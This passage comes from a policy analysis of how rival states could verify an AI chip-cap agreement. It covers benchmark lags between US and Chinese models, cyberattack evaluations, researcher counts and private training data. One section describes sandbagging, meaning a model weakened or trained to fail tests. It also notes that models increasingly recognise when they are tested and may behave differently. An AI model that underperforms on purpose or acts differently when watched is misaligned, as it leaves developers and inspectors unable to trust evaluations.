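The post's own comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks gives some support for private tests. It finds that open models trail by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Like Epoch AI, the post suggests that developers of open models tune them to the public tests, and that some test questions may have got into the training data. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. That problem does not affect CAISI's DeepSeek result, since CAISI ran the model itself.

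In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the method in more detail and rated the Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. The assessment had no abstract-reasoning benchmark, so the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six does not show that China was catching up.

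### Hacking tests of Kimi models

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of Moonshot's model. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 steps it achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

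China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final step, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so an attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

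The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that benchmark can vary for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment but 21.4% in results CAISI had reported two weeks earlier.

The large gap in scores may also overstate how many months K3 was behind. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Both models date from April 2026, so American developers had passed K3's score at least three months before its release. They may have passed it much earlier, but their scores were also rising fast. About 19 of the 44 points between K3 and the top American models came after Mythos Preview.

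A broader set of tests shows the lag in hacking skills more clearly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. The longer network attacks also test whether a model can keep to a plan, so UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

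Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new, better-defended networks. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's two newest models solved that network in every completed run.

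### Why another measure shows a gap of 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the United States and China close to parity. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the underlying figures. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on a public leaderboard, 2.7% more than Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The percentage means little, because leaderboards of this kind have an arbitrary zero. They are usually based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and only the difference between two ratings matters, which here is about 40 points. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would raise the percentage gap to 8% without changing how the models perform.

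On the usual chess-style scale, a 40-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time. CAISI's scale also equates 400 points with a tenfold change in odds, but on it Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points. The two comparisons use different Chinese models and different tasks. Two models may answer everyday questions almost equally well even if only one can break into a network or rewrite a large program.

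Tests that nearly every model passes also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on PUMaC, a mathematics competition for school pupils, which leaves little room to measure a difference between them. The most useful tests for an agreement would be hard ones close to the capability it forbids.

The choice of measure could change how safe a government thinks it is. Suppose that V4 Pro's whole lag came from worse methods and that efficiency rises tenfold a year. DeepSeek's own tests suggest a two-month lag, which would give the United States a 1.5× efficiency lead. In the worked example with 100,000 chips, China would then have 137 days between detecting an American breakout and the end of training. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag would raise the lead to 4.6× and leave China two days.

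### Testing between rivals

Each state would have reason to distrust the other's tests. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI and helping to advance American leadership. Its measurements may still be sound, but China would probably not accept them as a basis for chip caps.

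If a joint testing body published its questions, developers could train on them, but if it kept them secret, a state with a surprising result would have to accept the questions without seeing them. The states could jointly fix the tests and weights in advance, as CAISI does on its own, but they would probably argue over the weights, since a state strong in mathematics and weak in hacking would score better under some weights than others.

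Access is also unequal. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, but the leading American models are closed. Their developers would have to give Chinese testers special access, probably with safeguards disabled, as they were for CAISI and UK AISI. The US government would be reluctant to allow this because it would give the testers a powerful hacking tool.

Even full access to released models would not reveal a better model that a company or government had kept secret. An agreement could require states to submit models before release, but a state that wanted to hide its best model could submit a weaker one.

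A state that wanted to hide an efficiency lead could also weaken a model before handing it over. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. Moonshot openly did something similar for safety reasons when it reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The released model may therefore understate what Moonshot can build. A state could do the same in secret, for instance by training the model to fail certain tasks or by withholding the prompt that works best.

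Developers now want high scores because they attract customers. Under an agreement, a state would be more tempted to make its models look worse if a high score could lead to inspections or the loss of some of its chips. The accuracy of today's tests is therefore weak evidence that similar tests would work under an agreement.

A model might also underperform on a test without its owner intending it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that current methods cannot reliably deal with this. Such a model could behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which might mislead its developer as much as the inspectors.

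A test shows only what a model did under particular conditions. Better prompts, better tools, a larger token budget or further training might improve the result. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a lot more post-training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A test of K3 in July could not have shown what the same base model would do in October. Scher says that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

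Test scores can therefore prove that a state has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Equal scores would show that both states had reached the tested level, though one might still be able to go much further.

### Unexplained gains as a reason to investigate

Scher proposes a more limited use for tests under an agreement that restricts both compute and research. If states obey such an agreement, their models should stop improving. A model that does improve suggests that somebody has used more compute, found better methods or obtained better data. Inspectors would compare a state's new models with its old ones, so they would not need to decide whether two countries were equal.

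Scher treats such an unexplained gain as a reason to look further, for example at training code and records, not as proof of a violation. Researchers cannot accurately predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, so inspectors would not know exactly what score to expect. Scher places this method eleventh in a list of twelve for monitoring declared AI organisations, in rough order of priority, and considers it most useful where inspectors can see little of the development itself.

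Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between otherwise comparable models, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, inspectors who wanted to suspect only one honest model in twenty would have to ignore any apparent efficiency gain below about 11×, and would miss a secret 5× improvement about 70% of the time. They could probably do better with verified compute figures and several models from the same developer, since errors in the compute estimates cause some of the variation.

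Some gains would have innocent explanations. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 through post-training, so it might look suspicious to inspectors who knew only how much compute Moonshot had used to pre-train K3. Distillation could cause a similar false alarm. States would therefore have to declare the compute used at every stage of training and any outside models they had distilled.

The method would also miss some violations. Inspectors can test only the models they receive, so they cannot detect development that is entirely secret. A state could also develop a better training technique in small experiments and save it for a breakout. Its declared models would not improve, so inspectors would have no unexplained gain to investigate.

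## Where top AI researchers work and how much they speed progress

Testers cannot see a method that a state is holding back, so negotiators might try to judge the state's efficiency lead from the researchers who devise such methods. They would estimate how many good researchers the state has and how much those researchers speed up progress.

### Counting conference authors

Most counts of top AI researchers cover people with papers accepted by NeurIPS, the field's largest and most prestigious conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, did this for 2019 and 2022. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin and the country of their institution as their country of work. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference. *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, in The Information,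 reports a separate count by Carnegie China, a research centre.

| Count | Year | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| The Economist | 2025 | 32% | 37% |
| Carnegie China | 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The two counts differ by about four percentage points on the American share in 2022, but both show China overtaking the United States by 2025. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities top Carnegie China's ranking of institutions.

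China's lead is much larger when researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree than by where they work. Half of the 2025 NeurIPS authors earned that degree in China and 12% in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates work in America, where they make up about 35% of NeurIPS authors, the same share as American graduates.

"Top" is a loose label in these counts. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, up from about 1,400 in 2019, so the label now covers many more people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a far wider definition, based on research, data and models, and counts 220,520 top authors and inventors in the United States alone. The underlying data leave out China, so they cannot support a comparison between the two countries, although Stanford HAI's summary of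 the findings, *Research and Development* (2026), says the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

### What paper counts miss

Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but they publish less of their important work than they used to. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. An engineer who has spent years improving OpenAI's training code may therefore appear in none of the NeurIPS counts. The same counts may class a student who helped with one paper on medical images as a top researcher.

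This probably makes China look stronger than it is. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted and that China's open-source culture may encourage publication, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. China's researchers are also younger, with students making up 47% of them, compared with about 30% in the West.

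Staff lists show more directly who works at the laboratories, but only a few are available. Of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" came from China. American laboratories depend on Chinese-born researchers, but these lists do not show how the United States and China compare.

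The paper counts also match model performance poorly. By the 2025 NeurIPS figures, China has about 16% more top researchers than the United States, yet American models still lead the ECI. America's larger supply of chips explains some of the mismatch. Skill that the counts miss could explain the rest, so negotiators could not estimate an efficiency lead from the number of authors.

### The people behind DeepSeek

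Author lists are more useful when a company publishes its methods. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. China can therefore train people to build near-frontier models without sending them abroad.

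The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it treats this as a sign that America fails to keep the researchers it trains. The sample cannot show that, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's models and so leaves out nearly everyone who trained in America and stayed to work for an American company.

Some of the career histories may be wrong as well. They come from OpenAlex, a database that uses software to match papers to authors, and many Chinese researchers have the same name as another researcher. The 2025 study lists 15 DeepSeek authors as currently at American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, but some of these records probably belong to other people.

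Using citations to measure experience, as the studies do, is also risky. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in the first study and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. An inspector who used citations to estimate skill would have concluded that the team had become much more skilled in a year.

### Researchers on the move

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

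Younger Chinese researchers are less likely to go to America. About a third of the 2019 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, compared with 68% in 2025. More researchers are also returning. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share back in China rose from 12% to 28%, and Liu (2026) also reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back. MacroPolo (2019) had warned that its data might not yet reflect American visa restrictions and prosecutions, which were only beginning to affect people's choices.

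The Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. In Stanford HAI's data, which exclude China, America's 12-month average net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

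China still attracts few people from abroad. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey. China's gains come mainly from keeping its own graduates.

In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits reduce the chance that researchers will reveal methods or take jobs abroad, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, of the Singapore research school RSIS, as saying that the growing barriers on both sides would stop the movement of the "tacit layer", or unwritten know-how.

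### How researchers affect the speed of progress

A larger workforce should find better methods faster, but probably not in proportion to its size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the relationship with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly increase in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is compute efficiency and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes smaller percentage gains each year.

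If λ is 0.5, a state with twice as many researchers progresses 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast. It achieves in 12 months what takes its rival about 17. If λ were 1, doubling the workforce would double the speed. λ is plausibly below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating and wait for the same chips.

| λ | Speed with twice the researchers | Speed with a tenth | Speed with a hundredth |
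|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2× | 56% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 2× | 10% | 1% |

A low λ reduces the advantage of a large workforce, but it also makes research restrictions less effective. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to about 1–10% of its previous level. If λ is 0.5, research would still progress at 10–32% of its previous speed.

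Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so it estimates the ratio of their growth rates at about 1. If researchers were the only input, that ratio would equal λ/β. The data would then fit λ = β = 0.5 and λ = β = 1 equally well, but doubling the workforce would multiply speed by 1.4 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

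The ratio matters more than λ in a long agreement. If two states start with the same methods, keep their workforces constant and learn nothing from each other, the larger workforce's efficiency lead gradually approaches:

eventual efficiency lead = (ratio of researchers)^(λ/β)

With a ratio of 1, having twice as many researchers would eventually give a 2× lead. In the worked example with 100,000 chips, the follower would then have 85 days between detection and the end of training, instead of 229.

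That probably overstates the effect of researchers under an equal cap. The tripling of research effort included the chips used for experiments, which a cap would hold equal. If companies divide their spending sensibly between researchers and chips, researchers' share of it indicates how much research effort depends on them. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to one 2024 estimate. Doubling the workforce with the same chips would then multiply research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. With the same growth ratio of 1, the eventual lead would also be 1.26×, and the follower would have 170 days. But the estimate covers the cost of training models rather than all research, and companies may not divide their spending well.

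How much extra researchers speed progress under a chip cap depends on whether they can make up for a shortage of chips. If every new idea needs a large test, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. If careful analysis and smaller tests can replace large ones, a bigger workforce will gain more from a tight cap. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips, using past spending, was inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and chips and compare their progress. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips would be cheaper.

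### Whether a few people matter most

In the Jones equation, a new graduate and the inventor of a major training method each count as one researcher. If skill varies widely, two states with the same number of researchers could progress at very different speeds.

Part of that skill is research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas deserve a large test. Suppose two states each have enough chips to run 100 such tests a year. If 10% of the ideas chosen by one state's researchers work and 20% of those chosen by the other's do, the second state makes twice as many discoveries with the same chips. A cap makes this judgement more valuable because each failed test uses a larger share of a state's computing power.

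Tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, also matters. An experienced engineer may recognise from small irregularities that a training run is about to fail, or know which of a paper's recommended settings stop working in larger models. Someone who has only read the paper may need several expensive attempts to learn this.

Mistral AI's early progress suggests that a few experienced people can bring a new laboratory valuable knowledge. Three researchers founded the French company in April 2023. Two had worked on Meta's first Llama models, and the third on DeepMind's Chinchilla study. That September, Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters that outperformed Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the benchmarks Mistral reported. The founders' experience probably saved them a lot of time. But Meta and DeepMind had published much of the relevant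 work, so it is hard to know how much of Mistral's progress depended on knowledge that outsiders lacked.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, is a similar case. Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and could have taken jobs or research posts in America, but returned to China (The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026)). Yang is one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to Chinese institutions, and Moonshot later built Kimi K3. A retention rate of 87% may therefore be a poor measure of how much expertise left with the other 13. Still, stories like these are a biased sample, since few people write about a returning researcher whose company failed.

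DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 194 contributors, 18 of them as core contributors. Four of those 18 were also the core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper, and all four worked on every one of the company's first five papers. A small group clearly led the work, but this doesn't show whether others could have done it.

On the other hand, DeepSeek produced R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, within months of o1 and without many famous researchers. DeepSeek's authors averaged just over 1,000 citations in early 2025, compared with 4,403 for the people credited on o1. The medians were much closer, at 249 and 338, because a few very highly cited people raised OpenAI's average. But DeepSeek had OpenAI's example to follow. A state building a forbidden system might have no example, so judgement about which untried ideas will work could matter more in a breakout than it did for R1.

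### Assembling a team for a breakout

A secret AI project could be easier to notice because few people have the expertise it needs. Scher reports estimates ranging from thousands of people, if only technical staff at frontier companies are counted, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and every AI chip company employee is included. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Intelligence agencies could monitor a group that size for unusual hiring or for several specialists leaving their jobs at once.

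A secret project would need only a small part of this workforce. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, less than 1% of a workforce of 20,000. A government could also choose people who already work together, so that fewer would have to change jobs.

When researchers suddenly stop publishing, they can reveal a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker in AI because leading laboratories already keep their best methods secret. Limits on foreign travel would weaken it further, because a researcher's absence from conferences abroad would no longer seem strange.

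Watching for new teams would help least if a state broke out openly at a declared company. The researchers would already work there on permitted products, and the government would only have to reassign them. They would need little preparation because they would already know the code, the chips and one another. Inspectors might learn of the change from interviews or whistleblowers, but the list of employees would not change. Headcounts would also be much less informative if AI systems took over most of the research.

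Inspectors could not work out a state's efficiency lead even from an accurate list of its AI employees. A cap can count H100s as equal because they are nearly interchangeable, but engineers with the same degree and job title may differ greatly in what they can build. Even their employer may not know how good they are until they have tried something difficult, and a state preparing a breakout would have good reason to hide the results of that work.

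## Private and state-held training data

Two states with equal chips and equally good researchers could still train on different data. A government can collect data, buy it or order companies to hand it over.

### How better data saves compute

Training on a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether it comes from a physics textbook or a spam page. If half of a developer's text doesn't improve the model, removing it nearly doubles compute efficiency, provided enough good text remains. Recent public collections such as UltraFineWeb contain web pages selected by a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve performance. Developers also adjust the mix, for instance by including more code or mathematics.

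When good text is scarce, a developer can have a model write synthetic data, such as clearer versions of web pages or worked solutions to problems. A chip cap would hardly limit this. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, needs about 7 × 10^22 operations to write a trillion tokens. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do that in about half an hour at their training speed, though chips usually run less efficiently when generating text.

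For post-training, companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems, answers and examples of their reasoning. They also build practice environments for reinforcement learning. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon made for this purpose.

### How much algorithmic progress is really better data

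Epoch AI argues that better data probably accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold each year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Millidge makes a similar point about Llama 2 and Qwen3. Their designs and training set-ups are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Qwen3 was also trained on much more data, so this is not a comparison at equal compute. Spending on data is further evidence. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. But Millidge offers no detailed measurements and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes".

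Millidge proposed testing old and new recipes on old and new data at equal compute. Patel and Han ran this test and found that data had improved efficiency more than recipes had. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most of the progress to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. But Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their experiment excluded the largest change in design. And Gundlach and colleagues measured error in predicting text, which may miss much of the benefit that better data brings on practical tasks.

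Another objection is that when Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models, efficiency still seemed to rise several-fold a year. But distillation is only one way of improving data, and the remaining models could still have benefited from better filtering. Epoch AI thinks data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but is not convinced that together they explain the measured gains.

Much of this progress would not give a state exclusive data. Most of Patel and Han's collections were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the gain came from knowing which pages to keep. A rival could download the same archive and learn to filter it. In Patel and Han's experiment, data improvements raised efficiency by 1.51× a year, so a rival one year behind in filtering but otherwise equal would trail by a factor of only about 1.5.

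### Data that a rival could not download

The effects in this table are plausible but unmeasured, because no public experiment has compared the kinds of data a state might keep to itself.

| Kind of data | Capabilities it could improve | How a rival could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| User interactions with AI models | Understanding vague requests, everyday office work, correcting mistakes | Attract a similar number of users |
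| Commissioned expert data | Whatever the buyer pays for, such as programming, medicine or AI research | Hire its own experts |
| Government records | Medical and economic prediction, administration, surveillance | Use its own records, which may cover different people and subjects |
| Scientific and laboratory data | Biology, materials, fusion, chip design | Repeat the experiments |
| Military and intelligence data | Recognising targets, hacking, weapons design | Spy, or gather its own over many years |

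American companies have a large supply of user interactions. Epoch AI puts ChatGPT alone at close to a billion weekly users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China has its own advantage because its cheap open models attract users, and this adoption leads to further improvements. Developers have published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But people who run a downloaded model don't have to send their conversations to Alibaba, and American companies can study the published adaptations too.

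Expert data is easier for a rival to replace, but a state could stockpile it throughout a chip-cap agreement for use in a breakout, as it could with secret training methods. The cap would not prevent this, because writing training problems takes people and money rather than chips.

Some scientific data cannot be replaced with compute. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that scientists had measured over about 50 years. A developer without those measurements probably could not have matched AlphaFold even with a hundred times the compute. The archive is public, so it gave no country an advantage, but secret records of nuclear tests or of undisclosed software flaws might. A single efficiency factor would be misleading for capabilities that depend on such records.

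Specialised data may do little for general ability. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on web pages linked from Reddit. They think this is because their tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions. A government's archives could similarly improve a medical or military model while barely helping a system meant to replace AI researchers.

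Private text could become more valuable as training runs grow. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the 10^27 FLOP run in the worked example would need about 58 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. If two states had both used up the good public text, the one with more private text would have less need to repeat data or rely on synthetic data.

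### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Donald Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data with AI models and supercomputers. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls the federal data the world's largest collection of its kind. The department is to use the data to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

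Under the order, classification, privacy and intellectual-property rules still limit access to the data, and outside researchers need vetting. The energy secretary had 120 days to identify the first datasets and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By October 2026, the first-year total had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The American Science Cloud is meant to connect the laboratories' data, models and computers. Fermilab (2026), one of those laboratories, still described it in the future tense in June, but it had launched by August, according to GovCIO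 Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In its slides, LLNL (2026), a nuclear weapons laboratory, promises that research in priority fields will be 10 to 100 times faster. These are goals for science as a whole, and no public result from the first year shows how much federal data improves a model at equal compute. Foster (2026), in *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, argues that the practical work of sharing and managing data is harder than building models or obtaining chips.

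### China's National Data Administration

China's programme is broader and more industrial. In June 2026, the country's data policy agency, the National Data Administration, published a plan for datasets in 19 sectors, including health care, manufacturing and public security, and in five newer areas, such as robotics and self-driving cars. The agency's April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), covers every stage of training from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It calls for expert labelling, records of robots handling objects, and data on long, complex tasks for AI agents. Its goals for the end of 2028 include no numerical targets. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) describes the final version as less ambitious and suggests that officials were struggling with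 intellectual property.

The official totals have grown quickly. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) gives the 2025 figures, and Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | "High-quality" datasets | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 petabytes |
| March 2026 | Over 116,000 | Over 960 petabytes |
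| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 petabytes |

A dataset's size in bytes is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. At about four bytes per token, the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 would take up only 0.06 petabytes, less than a 25,000th of the June total. Video, scans and sensor readings take up far more space than text. Factory records may help only a factory's own model.

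Most of the datasets also seem hard for outsiders to find. Xinhua reported that a national platform, which began a trial in April, listed 1,350 datasets by the end of May. That is about 1% of the official total. Hoffman adds that progress in sharing data between government agencies has been uneven. The official definition of quality requires a "correct" viewpoint, so a dataset can meet a political standard without making a model more capable.

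Officials now put more emphasis on how useful the data is. At a meeting in Xiamen in November, they said that model companies now asked whether data was the right data, not only whether it existed, according to Xinhua. They also called for more expert labelling. As with the Genesis Mission, no public result shows how much the programme has improved any model.

### Whether China's population gives it an advantage

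People commonly claim that China has more data because more than a billion people live much of their lives through its apps and weak privacy rules let companies and the state use the records. Heavy use of AI adds to the supply. Xinhua reported that Chinese models processed an average of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Each day's total is over nine times the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, though much of it is presumably repetitive or written by models.

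Critics reply that the amount of data matters less than its variety and relevance. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, which describes a MacroPolo report, contrasts Google and Facebook, which have users from many countries, with WeChat, whose users are almost all Chinese. A facial recognition system trained only on Chinese faces may do badly elsewhere. Jason Matheny, then director of the research centre CSET, argued in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Shopping records may help a company recommend products, but training a model on them is unlikely to help it prove theorems.

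These objections predate ChatGPT. The newer argument is that China is short of text. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and some Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their books.

This argument also has limits. Chinese developers can train on English text, so the small share of Chinese pages mainly threatens their models' knowledge of Chinese language and culture. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, builds its own AI models and does not need to ask another company for Douyin's data. In a breakout, the government might order companies to pool data they now keep from one another. Hoffman notes that China's 2021 Data Security Law already requires the country's state-supervised data exchanges to give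 data to the security services on demand.

A general advantage from population therefore looks doubtful, but an advantage in particular fields is plausible. China's many factories and workers could supply data for robots, which the open web largely lacks. Its seven pilot cities for data labelling employ about 140,000 people. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that developers want, starts with first-person videos of hands handling objects. The length of the list suggests that a large population and many factories do not by themselves provide usable data.

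### An experiment at equal compute

No public study measures a national data advantage at equal compute. Patel and Han compared years rather than countries, and used only public text. Their design would nevertheless suit a national comparison:

1. Choose one training recipe and one way of splitting text into tokens that works equally well in English and Chinese.
2. Train one series of models on public data alone, a second on public data plus state A's private data, and a third on public data plus state B's. Use the same range of compute for each, for example 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and repeat the runs to measure chance variation.
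3. Test every model on new questions by people who have seen neither state's data, so that no dataset contains the answers. Score programming, science, hacking and other skills separately.
4. Find how much compute each series needs to reach the same score.

State A's data advantage in a given skill would then be:

data advantage = compute needed with B's data / compute needed with A's data

If models trained on B's data needed 2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a score that models trained on A's data reached with 10^21 FLOP, A's advantage would be 2×. If the models trained on B's data never reached the score, the researchers would have to report that instead of a factor. They would also need to train models of several sizes to see whether the advantage grew or shrank with compute.

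A second experiment would cover post-training. Researchers would give copies of one base model the same amount of reinforcement learning, training each copy on a different state's expert problems and practice environments.

The main obstacle would be access to data. Neither state would want to reveal its most valuable data, and a state that ran its own part of the experiment could leave the best data out. Compute would be a lesser obstacle, since a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 36 days on eight H100s at the worked example's speed. AI companies could start with a smaller test by training the same model with and without their users' conversations and publishing the difference.

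## AI systems as researchers on capped chips

AI models now do part of the work of AI researchers, so a state could run more copies of a model on its capped chips to enlarge its research workforce without hiring anyone. Under equal caps, the state with the better model would get more research from the same hardware.

### From chips to research labour

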